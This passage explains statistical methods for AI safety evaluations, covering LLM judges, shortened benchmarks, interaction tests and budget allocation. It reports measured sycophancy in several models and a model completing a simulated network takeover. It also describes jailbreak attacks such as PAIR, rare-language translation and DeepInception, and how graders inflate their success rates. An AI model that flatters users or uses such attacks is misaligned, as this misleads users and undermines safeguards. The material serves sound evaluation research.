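The pilot-based plan used its calls on new questions until all 200 had been asked, then added prompt wordings. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Asking each question once gave about the same error as the plan until the questions ran out, but then its error stopped falling, and at larger budgets the plan had roughly half as much. This advantage came from adding prompt wordings once no new questions were left, so a test with thousands of unused items would gain little from adding them at the same budget.

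Anand calculated how far additional items can improve comparisons when a judge assigns the scores. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the generalizability coefficient G approaches a ceiling:

G = system component / (system component + system–judge interaction)

The interaction measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour, and adding items does not reduce it. To estimate the ceiling, Anand collected 350,000 judgments of general answer quality on a 0-to-5 scale. The items came from three public chatbot benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected for large differences between systems. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate, so the figures for the six current models are more relevant to practice.

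| Items | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed for G = 0.8 with 30 items (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 / 2 |
| Selected items | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1 / 2 |

On MT-Bench, the ceiling with current judges is 0.798, so a single judge cannot reach the conventional target of 0.8 with any number of items. Adding items also reduces the smallest significant difference only slightly. In the nine-judge analysis, it fell from 0.63 points with 30 items to 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80. Anand found 17 published papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench, and every improvement was smaller than 0.54 points.

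Some of the 17 claims may still be correct. Anand treats judges as random, so the threshold applies to claims that should hold for other judges, and the weak and outdated models raise it. However, the threshold does not account for statistical power. A true difference of exactly 0.54 points would reach significance only about half the time, and a difference would need to be about 1.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of being detected.

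The way judges score the answers also changes the ceiling. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of assigning scores, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Choosing also introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 pp more often when its answer came first. With one judge and the order balanced, the smallest significant difference in win rates was still 10.1 pp with 500 items and 9.8 pp with 805. Anand's judges assessed general quality, so these figures don't transfer to safety verdicts, but the formula for the ceiling does.

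### Item response theory and shorter tests

Some items provide much more information than others. An item that every system passes cannot help to rank them. Item response theory (IRT), which examining boards use for tests such as the GRE, estimates how informative each item is. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a system passes an item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, which in a safety test means its tendency to give the response that counts as a pass. The item's difficulty b is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination a describes how sharply that chance changes with ability around b. A system whose ability is one unit above b has a 62% chance of passing if a = 0.5 and an 88% chance if a = 2.

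The information an item provides about a system is a² × P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the system passes it. If discrimination is equal, an item that the system passes half the time provides as much information as about 25 items that it passes 99% of the time. An adaptive test therefore selects the most informative item for the current estimate of the system's ability, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

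Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They removed items that had no usable answers or identical results for every model, which left 5,067 items. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters on three quarters of the models and tested the shortened benchmarks on the rest.

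The benchmarks measured more than one thing. Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and what the researchers call contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusals of harmless requests. A single short safety test would mix these factors, so the researchers built a separate 25-item test for each.

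| Factor | Typical error, selected 25 items | Typical error, random 25 items | Rank correlation with full result, selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

The researchers' online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the error as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small should produce almost perfect rank correlations, but the correlations are 0.83 to 0.94. The error figures make more sense on a scale from 0 to 1, where they would be roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

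On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, adaptive tests of about ten items had 18 to 34% lower error than ten random items and used 97 to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank as the tests grew. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Evaluators who can run 50 items per benchmark may therefore not need IRT, especially since estimating the item parameters requires first running many models on the full set.

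A shortened test can miss several things:

- **Rare failures.** The method favours items that divided earlier models and drops those that all of them passed. A new model might fail one of the dropped items.
- **Different failures behind equal scores.** In 41 pairs of models, 40-item tests could not tell the two apart on any benchmark, but the models in a typical pair still gave different results on 1,052 individual items.
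- **Changes in newer models.** Items that separated the 192 models may not separate their successors, so the parameters need regular checks.
- **Variation between runs.** The study collected one answer per item at zero temperature, so it does not show how much a ten-item score would vary if evaluators sampled new answers.

For the last of these reasons, Wang doubts that a few questions can give a reliable signal, and cites two earlier studies in which IRT worked poorly. An item's estimated discrimination can also be high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items retained only 28% of that discrimination, or 68% after a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values.

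A short test works well for frequent checks during development, when a sudden change in the results can prompt a run of the full benchmark. It is poorly suited to showing that a failure is rare, because even 25 randomly chosen items without a failure would leave an upper limit of 11% on the failure rate.

### Agent tasks that are expensive to run

Tests of AI agents often have few items and few runs because each run takes so long. "The Last Ones", a simulation built by the UK AI Security Institute, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

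The success rate doubled, but ten runs are too few to establish an improvement from this result alone. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, a gap at least this large would arise 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulation in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), a result even harder to distinguish from 3 of 10.

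A p-value of 0.37 does not show that the versions are equally capable, and other evidence suggests an improvement. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's report that the later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the later version as much stronger.

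Some claims can be established with one success. When a model first completed "The Last Ones", that run was enough to show that it could, provided the result was genuine. Estimating how often it succeeds takes many more runs, and estimating how well it attacks networks in general takes more simulations. Wang suggests getting more information from each difficult task than a pass or a fail. For "The Last Ones", evaluators could compare how many of the 32 steps each run completed, which would distinguish an agent that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 31.

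Rerunning the same tasks can also make results on larger agent benchmarks look more certain than they are. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows intervals that cover only the variation between runs of the same tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated them to include the choice of tasks and the effect of different scaffolds on different models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

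METR has a similar problem with its time horizons, because its test set contains few tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on those tasks, which helps explain why the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours under METR's usual scoring rule. If a model solved three of five such tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate on comparable long tasks would be 23% to 88%. Another 20 tasks with the same success rate would narrow it to about 41% to 77%.

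## Testing whether factors depend on one another

Map-reduce, the scaffold that splits an item into sub-questions, barely changed the average sycophancy score in Gringras's study. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.8% with direct calls and 34.2% with map-reduce. But the five models behind that average responded very differently to the same 500 items:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
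|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |

The average change for Opus and Llama is +1 pp because map-reduce made Opus agree with users much more often and Llama much less often. A developer who relied on this average would wrongly expect map-reduce to make little difference to either model.

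### A difference of differences

To measure this interaction, evaluators calculate the scaffold's effect on each model and subtract one effect from the other:

18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6 pp

If the scaffold affected both models equally, the result would be close to zero. The result's standard error combines the errors of all four rates. It is 3.9 pp with about 500 items per rate, treating the rates as independent, so the result is about nine standard errors from zero. The true standard error is probably smaller because all four rates come from the same items.

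Opus and Llama are the most extreme of ten pairs, and the largest of ten differences will tend to look large even by chance. A strict correction for ten comparisons raises the usual threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8 standard errors, which this result easily exceeds.

The same test can take the form of an extra term in a statistical model. Let M be 1 for map-reduce and 0 for a direct call, and let L be 1 for Llama and 0 for Opus. This equation then reproduces all four rates:

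rate = 49.0 − 16.8 × M − 38.0 × L + 35.6 × M × L

The first number is Opus's direct score. The next two are the effect of map-reduce on Opus and the gap between the models with direct calls. The last is the interaction, which applies only to Llama under map-reduce and brings its rate to 29.8%. Without that term, the equation must give both models the same change from map-reduce. The best-fitting version raises each model's rate by 1 pp and misses all four rates by 8.9 pp.

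With five models and four configurations, there are (5 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12 interaction terms. A Wald test checks all 12 together by comparing their estimates with the uncertainty in those estimates. If there were no interaction, the test statistic would average 12 and exceed 21 only 5% of the time. Gringras obtained a statistic of 183.9 for the sycophancy items.

### Why interactions need more data

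An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect of the same size. In a two-by-two crossed design, a main effect is the average of two differences, which partly cancels their errors, while an interaction is one difference minus the other, so the errors add up. The interaction estimate therefore has four times the variance of the main effect estimate (16σ²/N instead of 4σ²/N).

Suppose the unsafe rate is about 20% and the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

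| Effect to detect | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 pp | about 2,000 |
| Interaction of 5 pp | about 8,000 |
| Interaction of 2.5 pp | about 32,000 |

Giving every system the same items reduces these numbers, but the interaction still usually needs more data.

A non-significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that two factors are independent. Map-reduce changed GPT-5.2's sycophancy score by 2.1 pp more than Mistral's, with a standard error of about 4.4 pp. The 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +11 pp, so the effect may be the same in both models or differ by as much as 10 pp. To claim that a scaffold affects two models equally, an evaluator needs to set an equivalence margin, as Gringras did for the scaffolds.

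### Percentage points and odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. The odds of a safe answer are the share of safe answers divided by the share of unsafe ones, so 80% safe means odds of 4. The table applies both scales to Gringras's comparison of multiple-choice and open answers:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp | 2.2 |
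| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp | 7 |

The format matters four times as much for sycophancy as for BBQ when the effect is measured in percentage points, but about three times as much for BBQ as for sycophancy when it is measured in odds. The factor of 7 is imprecise because only five of the 600 open BBQ answers were unsafe.

Percentage points show how many additional unsafe answers to expect. Odds are more useful for checking whether the format affects two tests similarly when they start at different rates, since a test that starts at 94.3% cannot gain more than 5.7 pp. Gringras's Wald tests come from logistic regressions, so they measure interactions in log-odds.

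If a method has opposite effects on two models, method and model interact on either scale. Under map-reduce, the odds of a non-sycophantic answer roughly halved for Opus, from 0.96 to 0.47, and more than tripled for Llama, from 0.12 to 0.42. Readers can do both calculations when evaluators publish the rate for every combination of method and model.

### Tests across models and benchmarks

Gringras preregistered two interaction tests, one for configuration by model and one for configuration by benchmark. Both account for the repeated use of the same items. The last column of the table gives the value that the test statistic would exceed in 5% of cases if there were no interaction.

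| Test | Wald statistic | Terms | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration × model | 493.2 | 15 | 25.0 |
| The same, without Opus 4.6 | 314.9 | 12 | 21.0 |
| The same, without GPT-5.2 | 448.6 | 12 | 21.0 |
| Configuration × benchmark | 938.0 | 9 | 16.9 |

Neither Opus nor GPT-5.2 alone accounts for the interaction with the model. With 60,112 records, even small interactions would be statistically significant, so their size matters more than their p-values. Across all available benchmarks, map-reduce changed the safe rate by −15.5 pp for Opus, −15.1 for DeepSeek, −6.9 for GPT-5.2, −6.1 for Mistral, +0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and +0.9 for Llama. The pooled loss of 7.3 pp is close to the results for only two of the six models, GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

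Gemini's figure is not quite comparable with the others because it leaves out sycophancy. The sycophancy test does not have this problem, since its five models answered the same items.

Llama's +0.9 pp is also misleading. Its rates imply a loss of about 7 pp on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined, which the gain on sycophancy helps to offset. This is a three-way interaction, meaning that how a scaffold's effect varies between models depends on the benchmark. A table with one row per model would hide it, just as the pooled average hid the difference between Opus and Llama.

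A scaffold can also have opposite effects within one benchmark. The combined XSTest and OR-Bench set measures refusals of 375 harmless and 125 harmful requests. Map-reduce lowered GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but it also lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because three quarters of the requests are harmless, a scaffold that makes a model refuse fewer requests of both kinds can raise the combined score while making the model less safe.

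### Possible reasons for the opposite effects

An interaction test shows that the models respond differently but does not explain why. Map-reduce may make answers depend less on each model's usual habits. The five models' scores span 38 pp with direct calls and 16 pp with map-reduce. If the scaffold pulled every model towards a common level, Llama would rise from its very low score and Opus would fall from its high one. GPT-5.2 does not fit this explanation, because it had the second-highest direct score and still improved.

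Each sycophancy item describes the user, and a model that splits the item into sub-questions may copy the user's politics or opinions into them. Gringras also searched 2,483 sets of sub-questions for such details. Opus included them for 50.4% of items, and its answers to those items were non-sycophantic 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the rest. Llama included them for 25.8% of items, and its answers were non-sycophantic 12.4% of the time for those items and 35.8% for the rest.

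Among the five models, those that more often included the user's details in the sub-questions tended to have less favourable changes under map-reduce (a rank correlation of 0.90). This is suggestive, but Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and there were only five models. The models may also copy such details mainly when an item is political, and political items may attract sycophantic answers anyway. Removing the details from the sub-questions and rerunning the same items would directly test whether they cause the less favourable changes.

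### What five models can show about reliability

If models rank differently on different benchmarks, an average over a few benchmarks may poorly predict how they would rank on others. Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how well an average over four configurations and four benchmarks would carry over to other configurations and benchmarks. Gringras treated both factors as random and left out Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy scores.

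The generalizability coefficient G was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in the averaged scores reflected stable differences between models. The estimates imply a standard deviation of 2.6 pp for these differences and 4.5 pp for the error in comparing models. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so a developer could change which model looks safest by choosing different benchmarks.

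Gringras also projected that a larger study, with 8 configurations and 12 benchmarks, would have a reliability (G) of 0.51. It would have six times as many combinations, but about half of the variance would still be error. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 could take up to about 32 configurations and 48 benchmarks, four times as many of each.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for G runs from 0, which means no reliability, to 0.879, which would be good enough for most purposes. The projection has the same uncertainty. The larger study would reach about 0.96 if the true G were at the top of the interval, but would not help if the true G were 0.

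The interval is so wide because it comes from only five models. Gringras calculated it by bootstrapping: drawing five models at random from the five tested, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G each time. Opus had an overall safe rate of 80.5%, while the other four models were between 66.8% and 70.5%. About a third of the draws leave out Opus, so the models in them differ much less. Gringras made 10,000 draws, but five models can form only 126 different sets, so testing more models would add information while making more draws would add almost none.

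The results also depend on which data are included. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could use Gemini's valid scores, and 0.00 on the data before Gringras removed the faulty records. The interval included zero in every case.

Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable for this composite, because nobody has shown that it is reliable. But the interval reaches 0.879, so this composite could still be reliable, and so could others. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because the bootstrap resampled only the models and kept the same four benchmarks in every draw, although they are a small sample too.

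G would be considerably higher if the four benchmarks were treated as fixed, which would limit the claim to those benchmarks. The low estimate applies to the broader claim that the average describes a model's safety in general.

### When a judge's prompt depends on the judge

The effect of a grader's settings can also depend on which model is grading. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving the judge an expert role, on four open judge models in 27 languages. The judges rated text quality from 1 to 5 and produced more than a million scores.

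One strategy was to translate the judge's instructions into the language of the text. Compared with plain English instructions, this raised the average score from Gemma 3 27B by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse 32B by 0.32. Two Qwen models gave scores 0.10 and 0.20 lower. The average effect over the four judges is only +0.05, so reporting only that average would suggest that the language of the instructions hardly matters. For Yoruba texts, the same change raised Gemma's scores by 0.76 and lowered Aya's by 2.16.

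In all four tasks, the interaction explained more of the variance than the strategy alone:

| Task | Strategy | Judge × strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Summarisation | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Question answering | 5.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 3.6% | 29.7% |

The strategy also affected accuracy. On human-rated translations into African languages, translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.46, and Aya its lowest, 0.22. Choosing a prompt by testing it on one judge is therefore risky if another judge will do the grading.

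Part of the interaction may come from a few unusual results. With plain instructions, Gemma gave much lower scores than the other judges (an average of 2.29 in question answering, for example), so almost any change of strategy would have raised its scores. Most of the texts were human-written references, and many received scores above 4.5, which left little room for a strategy to raise them. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so poor translations may explain some of the losses.

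The study measured text quality, so its percentages do not apply to safety verdicts. But Messing's safety experiment also found a clear interaction between prompt and judge.

### When the grader decides which responses exist

In the examples so far, evaluators could combine the factors freely. They can't do this with some attack procedures, because the grader is part of the attack. Many attacks keep trying until a grader reports success, so the grader determines which responses exist to be assessed later. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can change the result even if a different grader produces the final score.

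Suppose an attack makes up to 90 attempts per request, and each has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response. A judge recognises every harmful response but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If all attempts and errors are independent, the reported success rate depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Make all 90 attempts and grade them without error | 60% |
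| Stop at the judge's first flag and accept its verdict | 84% |
| Stop at the judge's first flag, then grade that response without error | 42% |

Accepting the judge's verdict overstates the success rate because false alarms count as successes. Regrading the final responses with a perfect grader understates it, because about half of the attacks that stopped did so on a false alarm, and some of those would have succeeded if they had continued. Regrading can't count those successes because the attacks stopped before generating the successful responses.

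False alarms accumulate even if the system never complies. After 90 independent attempts per request, this judge would report at least one false success on about 60% of requests to such a system. A system that complies 1% of the time would get the same score from an error-free grader. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per request, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 1,750. Showing that the rate is this low would require more than 5,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

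This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that grades one response wrongly may well do the same for similar responses to the same request. Finding the actual figure requires testing the complete procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

### Evidence from eight attacks and three graders

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and compared three graders. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a known refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether a response is specific and convincing.

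In one experiment, they sent each request to Llama 2-7B 100 times without any attack. The table compares the results with those for a single response:

| Grader | One response per request | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |

With one response, the graders agree completely. With 100, they differ by up to 50 percentage points, so the effect of the grader depends on the number of attempts. Some responses that passed the keyword check were incoherent text containing words from the request. From an informal reading, one researcher estimated the true figure at about 42%, which suggests that repeated sampling also produced many real failures. The researchers had no formal human labels, and the paper does not fully specify which responses each grader received, so these figures do not give the graders'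 error rates.

The grader's effect also depended on the attack. These are average success rates over the three models for four of the eight attacks:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
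| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to two graders and the least successful according to the third. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English. They passed the keyword check because they contained no refusal, but they did not help with the request. A single adjustment for each grader's strictness could not reconcile the results, because the classifier is more lenient than Qwen3-30B on translation and stricter on persuasion.

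PAIR is the attack with a built-in stopping rule. In this study, Qwen3-30B judged each PAIR attempt, could end the search early and also graded the final responses. This overlap could inflate the score Qwen3-30B gave PAIR. PAIR scored higher with both of the other graders, but the researchers did not run it with a different judge guiding the search, so the overlap may still have affected the results. None of their experiments isolates the effect of stopping.

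Another of their results does not test for an interaction, though it resembles one. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The researchers then increased DeepInception from one response per request to five, and cut the rewriting attack from up to 25 responses to five and from five separate searches to one. DeepInception then led by 66% to 16%. Giving one attack more attempts and the other fewer could reverse the order even if both benefited equally from additional attempts. To test for an interaction, the researchers would have to run both attacks at the same budgets, for example 1, 5 and 25 responses. They did not repeat the experiments to measure variation between runs, and they make no claim of statistical significance.

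Evaluators can remove the effect of stopping at the first success by making a fixed number of attempts and saving every response. They can then apply each grader to the same responses and work out when the attack would have stopped under each one. This requires more attempts, because the attack continues after it succeeds, and it works only if the grader's verdicts do not influence later attempts.

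In an attack like PAIR, the rewriting model uses the judge's scores to revise its requests, so a different judge would lead to different requests. Evaluators therefore have to run the attack with each guiding judge and grade all the results with every final judge. With two judges, the four combinations are enough to show whether an attack scores especially well when the same judge guides and grades it. Evaluators can also run the procedure against a system that returns only harmless text. Any successes the procedure reports are then false, and their rate shows how much of a real result could have come from the procedure itself.

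## Dividing a fixed budget among items, graders, prompts and repeats

Variance components from a pilot can show evaluators how to spend the budget for the main evaluation. Generalizability theory calls this calculation a decision study. It predicts the error of designs that nobody has run yet:

1. Decide what the score should stand for, including whether the judges are fixed or random.
2. Run a small crossed pilot and estimate the variance components.
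3. List the designs that the budget allows.
4. Predict the standard error of each design from the components.
5. Choose one, run it, and check the prediction on data from outside the pilot.

Stanford AIMS Lab describes the choice as an optimisation problem of finding, for each budget, the numbers of items and raters that give the highest generalizability coefficient. For the unsafe rate or harm score of a single system, the aim is instead to minimise the standard error.

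### Three ways to spend 300 gradings

The worked table of four items and three judges can serve as the pilot. Its variance components were 6.22 for items, 3.67 for judges and 1.33 for the remainder. Suppose the evaluators can afford 300 gradings and have the same three judges. Each judge could grade a different 100 of 300 items. The predicted variance is then 6.22/300 + 3.67/3 + 1.33/300 = 1.25, and the standard error is its square root, 1.12.

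| Design | Standard error if the judges stand for comparable judges | Standard error if the target is the average of these three judges |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades 100 items three times each | 1.93 | 1.65 |
| One judge grades 300 items | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Three judges grade the same 100 items | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| Three judges rotate over 300 items | 1.12 | 0.16 |

The figures for repeated grading were calculated by treating all the remaining variance as run-to-run noise, which is the most favourable assumption for repeats. Even so, repeats make no difference, because the judge component is so much larger than that noise.

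If the result is meant to generalize to comparable judges, using three judges instead of one reduces the standard error by about 40%. Rotating the three judges adds 200 items but hardly improves on the crossed design, because 1.22 of the rotated design's variance of 1.25 comes from having only three judges. Rotating ten judges over the same 300 items would lower the standard error to 0.63.

The last column applies in cases such as when a regulator has named these three judges its official panel. Differences in their strictness are then part of what the score measures, and they cancel whenever each judge grades the same number of items. Only the items and the remainder contribute error, so rotation is about 40% more precise than crossing. A single judge does badly in this column because judge A scores 2 points below the panel's average and judge C scores 2 points above it. But if the evaluators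 care only about judge A's verdicts, judge A should grade all 300 items.

To check the prediction for rotation, the evaluators could split the 300 items in half, with 50 items per judge in each half. The two averages should usually differ by less than 0.6 points. Both halves use the same judges, so a small gap is no evidence about the judge component. Testing that component requires a new judge, whose average should typically differ from the panel's by about 2.2 points. One new judge is a weak test, but a gap of 6 points would suggest that the pilot had missed something.

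### What responses cost

The two designs with three judges use the same number of gradings, but rotation needs 300 responses from the tested system and crossing needs 100. The extra 200 responses matter little for short chat answers but a lot for agent tasks.

This example treats the three judges as the target and assumes that each grading costs 1 cent. If a response also costs 1 cent, a budget of $6 pays for 300 items with rotation or 150 with crossing, and rotation has the lower standard error (0.16 against 0.21). If a response costs $1, a budget of $103 pays for 101 items with rotation or 100 with crossing. Crossing then has a slightly lower standard error (0.26 against 0.27), because the two additional gradings add only 2 cents per response.

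Each item contributes a variance of 6.22 + 1.33 = 7.56 under rotation and 6.22 + 1.33/3 = 6.67 under crossing, which requires two more gradings per item. For a fixed budget, crossing is therefore more precise only if those gradings raise the cost per item by less than 13%, which happens when a response costs more than 14 times as much as a grading.

Anand's figures for comparing chatbots show the same trade-off. With MT-Bench's own grading instructions, reaching a generalizability coefficient of 0.75 takes either two judges on 30 items or one judge on 77. The judge counts in Anand's table assume that each judge grades every response three times, so the two-judge design needs 30 responses and 180 gradings per system. The one-judge design needs 77 of each. Two judges are cheaper only if a response costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a grading.

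The number of items a single judge needs rises steeply as the target coefficient approaches the highest value one judge can reach. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges on 30 items or one judge on 209. For 0.80, a single judge needs 860 items in one of Anand's two analyses, while in the other no number is enough. The estimated ceilings in the two analyses are 0.804 and 0.798, so a tiny change in the variance components can determine whether one judge can reach the target at all. A design whose predicted coefficient only just meets the target is therefore a poor choice.

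Judges also differ in price and consistency. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) notes that a small specialised judge may be more reliable than an expensive general model in some domains, and proposes an algorithm that learns each judge's noise while it spends the budget. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) similarly directs more of a single judge's calls to the responses whose scores vary most. These methods help when each response needs an accurate score, but they are less useful for estimating an average over hundreds of responses, because averaging already makes run-to-run noise small.

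### Projected savings on AILuminate

Messing ran a decision study on the AILuminate data, in which judges were the main source of variance. The study covered 360 designs with different numbers of items, judge prompts, judges and repeats. The baseline design had 141 items, each graded once by one judge using one judge prompt.

| Design | Grading cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | – |
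| More judges on fewer items | 1 | 9% lower |
| 141 items, 3 prompts, 3 judges | 9 times | 49% lower |
| 141 items, 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 repeats | 120 times | only 3% lower again |

The most expensive design gains so little because it uses the same 141 items and three judges. Adding prompts and repeats does not reduce the judges' disagreements about which responses are unsafe.

All of these designs are cheap. At the prices Messing paid, the ninefold design would cost roughly 30 cents and the 120-fold design about $4. After funding the ninefold design, a team would do better to spend any remaining money on additional judges, new items or human labels than on more repeats.

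These gains are projections from the same data used to estimate the variance components. Messing came closest to testing them on new data with the Chatbot Arena matches. Messing fitted a decision study to 80% of the matches and projected that averaging over judges and prompts would reduce the standard error by 53 to 59%, depending on the category. Categories with larger projected reductions also tended to show larger gains in agreement with human votes (rank correlation 0.80), but with only four categories, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. Agreement with voters is also a different quantity from the standard error, and Messing measured it on all the matches, including those used for fitting.

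### Rotating the judges

Messing's formula assumes that every judge grades every response with every prompt, so it doesn't cover rotation. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out when rotation is the better choice. Their target is the average of a fixed panel of judges, and they write each score as a sum:

score = panel average for the tested model + scenario + response + judge offset + remainder

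A scenario is a test item. The response term covers differences between repeated responses to the same scenario, and a judge's offset is the distance between that judge's average and the panel's. With n scenarios, m responses to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P to grade every response, the variance of the average score is:

scenario / n + response / (n × m) + remainder / (n × m × K) + (judge / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

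The last term disappears when K = P, because the offsets of the whole panel add up to zero.

Zhu and colleagues then compared three ways to allocate B gradings per scenario. The scenario term is the same for all three, so the table doesn't include it.

| Method | Remaining variance, multiplied by n × B |
|---|---|
| All judges grade each response | P × response + remainder |
| A randomly chosen judge grades each response | response + judge + remainder |
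| Judges take turns, one per response | response + remainder |

Under this model, rotating the judges is never worse than the other two methods. Random assignment leaves an imbalance between strict and lenient judges, and having all judges grade each response leaves fewer different responses to average over. To rotate judges, evaluators shuffle the scenarios so that no judge receives a whole topic, then assign judges in a fixed order that continues from one scenario to the next. This works even with one grading per scenario, and the judges' offsets cancel exactly if the total number of gradings is a multiple of the panel size. Judge prompts can rotate in the same way. With three judges and two prompts, each of the six combinations would grade 50 of 300 items.

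The comparison measures the budget in gradings and leaves out the cost of generating responses. With five judges and five gradings per scenario, rotation needs five responses per scenario, while crossing needs one. Evaluators of expensive agents should include that cost before they adopt rotation.

### Why judges dominate the average on MT-Bench

Zhu and colleagues tested their predictions with five models, which also served as the five judges. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, and they collected ten responses to each. MindEval has 50 simulated mental-health support conversations scored from 1 to 5, with five responses each. These are the MT-Bench estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model:

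| Source | Variance of a single score | Divided by | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.530 | 80 | 0.019 |
| Response | 0.266 | 80 | 0.003 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 1 | 0.947 |
| Remainder | 1.486 | 80 | 0.019 |

Scenarios account for 36% of the variance of a single score, the largest share, and judges account for 22%. The average score covers 80 scenarios but only one judge, so judges account for 96% of its variance and scenarios for 2%. For the other four models, judges account for 95 to 97% of the variance of the average.

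The paper describes scenarios as the largest source of variance in single scores on MT-Bench, but its estimates support this only for Qwen and GPT-5.2. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges contribute more than scenarios do. On MindEval, judges contribute more for all five models, probably because every conversation uses the same scoring criteria and only the simulated patient changes.

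With five gradings per question on MT-Bench, rotation had 27 to 40% less variance than random assignment for a fixed set of questions. If the score is also meant to hold for comparable questions, the variance includes the scenario term, and the same estimates imply a reduction of 8 to 14%.

Zhu and colleagues also drew 5,000 random subsets of the data for each method and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

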